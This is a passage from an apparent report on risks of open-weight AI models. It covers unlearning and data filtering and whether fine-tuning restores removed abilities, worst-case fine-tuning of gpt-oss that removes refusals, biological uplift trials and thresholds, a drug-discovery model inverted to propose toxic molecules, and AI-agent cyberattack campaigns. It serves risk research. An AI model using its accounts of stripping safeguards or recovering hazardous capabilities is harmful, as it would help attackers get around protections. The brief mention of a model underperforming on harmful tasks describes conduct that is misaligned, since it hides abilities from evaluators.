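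*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) warns that an unlearned model may only have suppressed the knowledge, even if it does as badly on a test as a model that never saw the material. Training the model again shows whether the knowledge is still there. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods this way, and none prevented the models from recovering the knowledge. Only some of the methods' inventors had claimed that their method would prevent this.

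The method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) is meant to remove knowledge with little damage to other abilities, but the removal does not withstand full fine-tuning. The developer can reapply the same change after fine-tuning, which restores much of the effect. A company that offers fine-tuning of a hosted model could do this for every customer, but it would not help with downloaded weights, because a person who wants the knowledge would not reapply the change.

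*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents an unlearning method designed to withstand retraining. It cautions that developers might trust unlearning too much, since the experiments did not cover every way to recover the removed knowledge.

Complete removal would not guarantee safety either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs an example in which a model contains no information about an excluded dataset but acquires the missing ability in a single training step. This is possible because how fast a model learns depends on how its weights are arranged as well as on the information they contain. The example rules out a general proof that a model is tamper-resistant because it lacks certain information. It does not show that ordinary filtered models learn this quickly, and those of O'Brien and colleagues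 did not.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI investigated whether others could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). High is the level below Critical in OpenAI's system. In biology, it means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also investigated whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

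Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make one version of gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They compared both versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model rated below High, and also compared the biology version with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

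In biology, the altered model improved substantially, partly because it stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already came close to the unaltered gpt-oss.

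The extra training made little difference in hacking. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on any of the simulated computer networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either area, and the company released the weights.

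This was a better test than measuring how often the released model refuses, but the result is an estimate. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data, used fairly simple tools and did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a more capable attacker might have got further. They also did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with them, which would make the risk added by gpt-oss look larger than it was.

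They found no clear benefit from one of OpenAI's precautions. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had learned from the full amount. A model may still learn a fact from half the documents that mention it, so this result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where both filters removed every flagged document from the main stage of training.

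The conclusion applied to gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Even then, OpenAI was treating its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model had matched one of Anthropic's strongest hosted models of June 2026 on three simulated networks. OpenAI's tests used different networks, so the scores are not comparable. But a developer repeating OpenAI's tests with a current model could not assume the result would be as reassuring.

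Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, as far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release. Other developers have since published related but weaker tests. DeepSeek's tests without filters, for example, do not show what fine-tuning could add. Moonshot removed some of a model's training data and measured how much hacking ability the model lost, but did not report in its announcement any attempts to restore that ability.

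### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking data

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October 2026 and published the weights in November. During training, its engineers noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws, although they had not set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that they traced the ability to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. They removed both from the training of the open-weight version and kept ordinary programming tasks.

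Moonshot then gave two versions of the model a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software and asked them to develop working attacks. The version trained on all the data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. Removing the data therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

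Hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming that a strong programmer can work out much of it without being taught. This is probably why the removal had less effect than the filters in *Deep Ignorance*, which targeted specialized facts found in relatively few documents.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with open weights, and it does not claim to have made the model harmless. It said that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. Like DeepSeek's release tiers, this standard becomes less strict as other companies' models improve. Maier notes that outsiders cannot check the comparison because Moonshot used an internal test. AISI's results show that the model was still very capable at hacking, but not how much removing data reduced that ability, because AISI did not have the version trained on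 all the data.

### Evo 2 and missing viruses

Evo 2, released by the Arc Institute in 2025, is an open-weight model that learned from DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. As intended, the model did poorly on those viruses.

Later that year, Wei and colleagues tested the exclusion and found that fine-tuning could restore some of the missing ability, and that the model had some relevant ability even without fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite this work as part of the evidence for their view that filtering works less well on narrow topics. One possible reason is that patterns a model learns from other genomes carry over to the missing ones. Predicting DNA sequences is far from making a dangerous virus, so these tests are better evidence of whether the exclusion lasts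 than of how serious the threat is.

### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would repeat *Deep Ignorance* with a model near the frontier. A developer would train two versions, identical except that the training data for one was filtered, and give both to independent teams with realistic budgets. The teams would have to find their own training data, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be the main obstacle, and could let the models search the web. They would record how much money, time and expertise it took to make the filtered version as useful for harm as the unfiltered one.

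If a team could recover the capability that filtering removed with $5,000 and a weekend of work, filtering would stop casual users but not an organized group. If several good teams each spent a million dollars and failed, the developer would have strong evidence, though not proof, that the safeguard would last against most attackers. A new technique could still make recovery cheaper after the weights were public.

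Such an experiment would be expensive, since the developer would have to train a large model twice. A smaller version would start with models of several sizes. Larger models might recover missing knowledge with less data because they learn more efficiently, in which case the results for small models would be too optimistic. Developers could also publish the kind of comparison that Moonshot made and then fine-tune the released version to see how much of the lost ability returns.

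Even a lasting safeguard protects only the model that has it. If restoring dangerous knowledge to one model would cost $1 million, but a person can download an equally capable model that already has it, the first developer's work has prevented little. The benefit of filtering therefore depends on whether other developers of comparable open-weight models do it too.

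## How much models add to chemical and biological threats

The value of a lasting safeguard depends on how much harm people could do without it. For chemical and biological weapons, that harm is hard to measure because researchers can't run experiments with real weapons. They instead use harmless laboratory tasks, written plans and expert opinion. Their estimates of how much models help range from almost no benefit for novices in a laboratory to large time savings for scientists planning a project.

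### A drug-discovery program in reverse

A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to discuss how others might misuse its methods. The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and normally gives them points for a useful effect on the body and deducts points for predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity also earned points.

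In 2022 the team reported that the software took less than six hours to propose 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. It ran on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The list included known chemical weapons, although none of them were in the training data, and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic. The known weapons are a reason to take the other predictions seriously.

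The company could not have built this software for peaceful use only, because the program has to predict which molecules are toxic in order to avoid them. Anyone who controls the scoring can use the same predictions to look for toxic molecules.

To turn the list of candidates into a weapon, someone would have to find out which predictions were right, work out how to make the substance, obtain the ingredients and survive making it. The team did not make or test any of the molecules, and chose not to narrow down the list by computer because they wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that producing so many candidates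 so quickly could still speed up weapons development. These views are compatible, because the experiment showed how fast one early step can be but did not test the later ones.

In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the team left out details, and the editor and reviewers cut more, according to Ekins. The team also proposed that developers of such software screen their users and offer access only through an online service. These restrictions could work for the company's own program, but similar open-source software was already easy to get.

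### Knowledge, planning, laboratory skill and supply

Making a chemical or biological weapon takes several stages, and a model can help more with some than with others.

| Stage | What it takes | How a model can help | What limits the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding the science | It can explain a subject, summarize papers and answer follow-up questions | Much of this is already in libraries and online |
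| Planning | Choosing an approach and foreseeing problems | It can draft and criticize plans | A plan may contain errors that only an expert would notice |
| Laboratory skill | Doing the work by hand and noticing when it goes wrong | It can suggest causes of a failure from a description or photograph | People learn much of this skill by watching and practicing |
| Supply | Getting materials, equipment and a place to work | It can help find out what a project needs | Money, laws and suppliers' checks still stand in the way |

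Suppose that a novice has a 50% chance of getting through the first stage, 40% for the second, 5% for the third and 20% for the fourth. These numbers are invented to show how the stages combine. The chance of getting through all four is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. A model that guaranteed success in the first two stages, knowledge and planning, would raise this to 1 in 100. That fivefold increase is the most that better explanations and plans could provide. To raise the chance further, the model would have to help in the laboratory or with supplies.

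The third stage may be no obstacle for a trained scientist with a laboratory, who may instead lack knowledge of a neighboring field or the time to read hundreds of papers. Models are good at supplying that knowledge and saving that time. How much a model helps can therefore vary greatly from person to person, even if it gives them the same answers.

### Language models and specialized models

MegaSyn is a specialized model that works with molecules rather than text. Other specialized models learn from DNA or proteins, such as Evo 2, whose developers left some viruses out of its training data. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) covers these biological models. Specialized models help mainly with planning, because they can propose candidates or predict what they will do. They do not explain the results to a beginner, so they are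 most useful to people who already know what to ask for. Some also run on modest computers, as MegaSyn did, so a shortage of powerful chips would not stop someone who had a copy.

General language models can help with all four stages and can write and run the code that specialized tools require. This could let people use those tools who could not do so alone. Language models are also starting to do some of the specialized work themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic described two tests of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could predict or design what a biological sequence does. One compares the model with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, and the other with publicly available specialized models.

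### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of laboratory skill, which took place in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and were randomly assigned to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

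Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modeled virus production. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

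However, the trial was too small to show that models don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Because so few did, the result is compatible with anything from a three-quarters reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

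The model group did slightly better on other measures. In the easiest core task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also finished this task about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the model group than in the internet group. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

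The participants' records suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for the easiest core task but often recommended the wrong materials for a harder one. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often as people without models. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a skill that is hard to describe. Using the models more did not make success in the easiest core task more likely, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work.

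The trial covered the third stage and parts of the first two. It left out supply almost entirely, since participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory. They also did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

### Developers' thresholds and trials

Developers have mostly tested knowledge and planning, which are cheaper to study. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one such trial with human participants among seven leading developers. In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on whether they covered the key steps. Such a trial can show whether a model improves a plan, but not whether anyone could carry it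 out.

Developers use such tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type. CB-1 resembles OpenAI's High level in biology, which also concerns help with known threats.

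A developer may treat a model as if it has crossed a threshold without having shown that it has. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year for a similar reason. These decisions are evidence that the companies were cautious and that their tests could rule out little, but they do not show that novices had gained a dangerous ability. Anthropic still finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether its models cross the CB-1 threshold, and treats them as if they do.

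Much of the newer evidence comes from expert ratings. Specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert had yet given any Claude model a 4.

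In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, two of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with someone skilled in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. With only five teams, the scores are weak evidence about the size of the effect.

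Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. The model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that took expertise to notice. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of about ten. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of these weaknesses. Anthropic therefore put it in the same category, above CB-1 and below CB-2.

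The next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did better in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment, in which graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports written with it, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5. The participants had 16 hours, or about two working days, so the estimate implies that the model made them roughly seven times as fast. But this is the graders' guess, not a comparison with people who did the task unaided. No report had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

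Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 but asked what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. Mowshowitz also warned that a series of modest improvements could end in a sudden jump that these methods would not catch in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, noted how much that decision depended on tests that require a lot of human work. Such tests are slow and usually small, so a developer that releases a new model every couple of months will struggle to run a thorough one each time.

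The CB-2 threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. It now concerns replacing world-leading specialists, a change Anthropic calls a clarification. But a model that greatly speeds up a competent team could arguably meet the old description without meeting the new one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but also wrote that, without safeguards, it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That warning is at least as relevant to a decision about open weights as the threshold is.

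### Why the results seem to conflict

The main studies differed in who took part, what they did and which model they used.

| Study | Participants | Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Several from mid-2025, with filters off | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
| Anthropic, expert ratings | Specialists in biology and chemistry | Developing scenarios | Mythos 5.1, mostly without safeguards | Median rating of 2 out of 4 from the biologists |
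| Anthropic, team exercise | Five biologists, each with a language-model specialist | A written defense plan in 16 hours | Mythos 5.1, mostly without safeguards | Non-specialists came close to specialists |

Part of the difference probably comes from who was using the model. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 often caught its errors, while others carried them into their plans. Novices in the laboratory trial had the same problem when models recommended the wrong materials. Leading specialists can spot the errors but have less to learn from the model. The people who gain most may be trained scientists working just outside their own field, who know enough to question an answer but would have taken a long time to find it themselves. No trial has directly compared these three groups.

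Bench work is also a harder test than a written plan. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, while experts averaged 0.22. But Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on tests like this one, and those models gave novices little help in the laboratory. Some automated tests may not measure the ability they are named for. Anthropic plans to retire one on DNA design because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work.

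The models in the laboratory trial were also more than a year older than Mythos 5.2. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them are both improving. Nobody has repeated the laboratory trial with a 2026 model, so the newer results may be better because the models improved, because the participants were experts, or because planning is easier than bench work. Much of the disagreement about this evidence comes from people treating one of these explanations as established.

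### What a holder of the weights could do

A test of a hosted model measures the model together with its safeguards. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Testing only Fable would reveal little about what the model knows about dangerous biology, but someone who stole the weights would have the abilities available through both services.

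The safeguards can also change while the model stays available. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts that experts sorted into three groups: topics that should be off limits, topics for verified researchers, and topics for everyone. SecureBio regularly sends them to models from ten developers. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37% to 57%. Such results help in judging a service, but what a service refuses can change without any change in what its model can do.

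Refusals can hide a model's ability, so Anthropic ran its human tests and several automated ones mostly on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or did worse than it could on harmful tasks. Someone with the weights could train those refusals away. They could also fine-tune the model on specialist texts, connect it to laboratory software and ask it thousands of questions without a provider noticing a pattern.

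The difference may be smaller than it seems. Anthropic thinks some of the faults its testers found, such as overconfidence, may be worse in the version without safeguards. If so, carelessly removing the safeguards could produce a more obedient but less reliable assistant. A skilled team could probably avoid much of this damage, since OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss did about as well as the original on difficult science questions.

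OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss are the most direct evidence about open weights, but they date from the summer of 2025 and involved questions rather than laboratory work. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models with their filters off, is another rough guide. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by several months, so people could probably download models about as good as those in the trial by the first half of 2026. If so, a novice using one would have gained little in the laboratory, at least if the model had not been trained further.

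That comparison becomes less reassuring as open-weight models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the hosted model Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Those tests do not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good in biology. If it is, Anthropic's warning would already apply to a model that anyone can download. Moonshot or a government institute could test the model's biology skills now with its refusals removed, which would be quicker than a laboratory trial.

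### A trial large enough to tell

A better laboratory trial would need more people or easier tasks. Let *p*₁ be the success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it. For a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement at the 5% level in a one-sided test, each group needs about

*n* = 8.6 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. If models doubled the internet group's 6.6% success rate to 13.2%, *n* would be about 350, or 700 people in two groups. If participants had more time and the rates were 30% and 60%, 45 people per group would be enough. A longer trial could therefore be more informative than a larger one, as long as most participants stayed to the end.

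The choice of comparison is just as important. Hong and colleagues compared models with the internet, which was the right test of whether language models help at all. But a developer deciding whether to publish new weights needs to know the marginal risk. A study of that risk should give one group the best open-weight model already available, a second group the new model after a skilled team has removed its refusals and fine-tuned it for the work, and a third group only the internet. Researchers could then tell whether a small increase over the existing model was part of a large increase over having no model.

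Participants should include trained scientists from other fields as well as novices, with enough practice to use the models well. They should carry out one harmless project from start to finish, including ordering materials from mock suppliers who check their customers. The researchers should decide beforehand how large an increase would be too large. Much of the design already exists, since Hong and colleagues used independent judges, registered their main measure before the trial and asked an advisory board whether it was safe to publish.

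If a large trial ruled out the new model raising novices' success by more than a tenth over the existing open-weight model, fears about novices would be a poor reason to withhold the weights. If the model doubled trained scientists' success, the developer would have a strong reason to withhold them, even if novices gained nothing. Neither result would show how many people want to make a chemical or biological weapon, or how often real suppliers would stop them.

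The result would also go out of date. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time newer models were available. Researchers could repeat a smaller version of the trial with each generation of models, keeping the tasks the same so that the results could be compared.

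## How much models add to cyberattacks

A cyberattacker works entirely on computers, so a model connected to the right software can carry out a step, check immediately whether it worked and try again. The attacker doesn't need laboratory skills, the lack of which held back the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Criminals and governments also break into computers often, so researchers can study real attacks as well as tests.

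### The same flaw serves repair and attack

Software is a clear example of dual use. Suppose a program reserves room for a name of 100 characters but never checks the length of the name it receives. A programmer who wants to repair the program and an attacker who wants to exploit it both have to find the faulty line and an input that makes the program fail. The programmer then corrects the line, checks that the rest of the program still works and gets users to install the new version, while the attacker tries to use the failure to break into computers that run the program.

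### What attackers hand over to models

In 2026 many attackers used models through agentic frameworks, which are programs that let a model work toward a goal over many steps. The best known is ARTEX, which a Chinese developer published in July for penetration testing. Penetration testers attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points. According to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), the operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. One agent plans the next step, other agents run ordinary security tools, and the results go into a shared record that guides later steps.

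These systems save the most time on searching. They survey an organization's systems, try known weaknesses, read the results and work out what else they might reach from a first foothold. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said that human intruders typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500 (Kapko, 2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*). The number of commands is a poor measure of progress because an agent may waste many of them, but one operator can run agents against many organizations at once.

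In the cyberattack campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that a typical attacker already has the tools these agents run, but that the frameworks still bring "an uplift in capability". The gain is in speed, thoroughness and lower cost. An agent that checks everything is much more likely to find a forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years. The agents are noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

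### The rise since September

On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said such attacks had become cheap because the frameworks were widely available and attackers could combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without the provider's permission.

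Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is more than seven times as many per day. Observers suspect that many of the breaches involved AI, but the figures don't show how much of the increase it caused. The total includes breaches that did not involve AI, and one break-in at a shared supplier could lead to reports from many of its customers.

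CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. Some of this increase may reflect better detection, since the company was learning to recognize the frameworks at the same time.

On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers had used AI against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026) pointed out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not say how many attacks there had been or who was responsible. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

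Attackers may have become much busier without yet exploiting many of the flaws that AI has newly uncovered, which would explain why the NCSC's earlier statements seem to conflict with its later account. On November 3 its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core the month before. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The attacks that the NCSC described three weeks later relied on familiar weaknesses such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections.

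### How often investigators can identify the model

Investigators cannot tell whether open weights matter unless they know which model an attacker used and where it ran. The victim's records contain the commands that arrived but do not identify the model that generated them, and several models could have produced the same commands. The public warnings from the NCSC, the FBI and CISA do not break incidents down by model, so there is no overall figure for how often attribution succeeds, though individual cases show what it depends on.

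In July 2026, for example, someone used up to eight AI agents over four days to attack Taiwan's government. The agents mapped 21 systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, according to the opinion article *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). Dream, the Israeli firm that described the attack, could not determine which model the agents used. Investigators had more success identifying the model in three other cases that year.

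| Case | Model | How investigators knew |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russia-linked espionage against Ukraine | Claude, a hosted model | Anthropic found the activity on its own service |
| Espionage by Vapor Panda, a group CrowdStrike links to the Chinese state | DeepSeek, an open-weight model, and a commercial model that CrowdStrike did not identify | The attackers exposed their own control server, and CrowdStrike recovered records of the agents' work |
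| Attacks by several groups linked to the Chinese state | DeepSeek and other open models | The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 watched the groups' operations |

TeamT5 found that the groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using these models to survey targets and write malware. This is the most direct evidence that open models increase the number of attacks. However, Lee's summary does not specify whether the groups ran the models on their own machines, or how many attacks they would have carried out with another model.

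Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they are not typical, because investigators tend to publish the cases they understand best. Attackers who run a model privately and secure their own servers leave much less evidence, so a count of identified models would probably understate the use of private copies.

Recognizing the tool used in an attack does not necessarily reveal who used it. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes the use of the ARTEX framework to steal data from South Korean financial institutions. Investigators recognized the framework but did not identify the people behind the attack.

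### A campaign on Claude and a campaign on DeepSeek

Anthropic disclosed the campaign against Ukraine on September 10 (Vicens and Baptista, 2026, *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*). Because Claude is a hosted model, the company could see the group's requests and disrupt the operation. It also used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

A banned group could still buy resold access or switch to another model. In the published cases, which run from December 2025 to August 2026, attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except in one distillation case that involved the stronger Fable or Mythos class. This may be because Anthropic protects its strongest models better, because fewer people had access to them, or because the company missed some misuse.

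Vapor Panda's campaign began on October 17. In 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, defense companies and telecommunications providers. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had confirmed a break-in, or had moderate confidence in one, at about 70% of the targets (roughly 140). It had confirmed further activity inside the networks of only nine, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) noted that no government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings by early November.

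People can download DeepSeek's weights or pay to use its models as a hosted service. If Vapor Panda ran its own copy, DeepSeek could not have seen or stopped its requests. If the group used DeepSeek's service, the company had a good chance of noticing, because the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion alone. Lee complains that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their products, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group used the service or its own copy.

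The provider of the second, commercial model may also have been able to see part of the campaign. This weakens the case as evidence about open weights, because somebody else probably hosted at least one of the models the group used. A mistake by the attackers eventually exposed the agents' work. The campaign was still going on at the end of October.

When attackers run the model themselves, defenders can find evidence only in the victims' systems and the attackers' other equipment. Defenders may have no more evidence when a provider hosts the model but does not look for misuse.

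### Why patching speed decides who gains

Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little to this threat, but they assumed that defenders would keep getting the best tools and would use them. Software maintainers have begun to use them, and major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was.

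If attackers can exploit a flaw before an organization installs the fix, the organization is exposed for the days in between. Suppose that, after a fix comes out, attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw and the organization takes 40 to install the fix, so it is exposed for 10 days. If models cut the attackers' time to 2 days and the organization still takes 40, it is exposed for 38. If both sides instead become ten times as fast, attackers need 3 days and the organization takes 4, so it is exposed for 1. AI can therefore help defenders overall even if it speeds up both sides equally, but an organization that keeps its old schedule is exposed for much longer.

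Some organizations cannot move that quickly. A hospital has to check that an update will not stop its equipment from working, and a factory may have to wait until it can halt production. Attackers do not have these constraints. In September, the NCSC's David Chismon argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he expected attacks to increase as a result (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker whose agent makes a mistake can usually try again, but a defender's agent might shut down the service it was supposed to protect.

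The FBI wants organizations to automate at least the basic responses, such as cutting off an infected computer or canceling a stolen password, and to let staff review them afterwards (Constantin, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, 2026). Staff can reverse these measures fairly easily if the system was wrong. People remain a bottleneck in larger emergencies. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) relayed an NBC News report that some organizations seeking urgent help after a break-in had been turned away.

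The pressure on defenders will probably grow. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on December 1 the NCSC advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. The advice responded to news that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise, which had no deliberately planted flaw.

Open weights let defenders run a capable model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM 5.2 when it investigated its break-in, but they also let attackers run it unobserved. While the best models are available only as hosted services, software maintainers can use them to find flaws before attackers can privately run a model as good. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated this lead at six to seven months in cybersecurity. That lead does little to help an organization that takes a year to install the fixes.

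### Proofs for 123 software libraries

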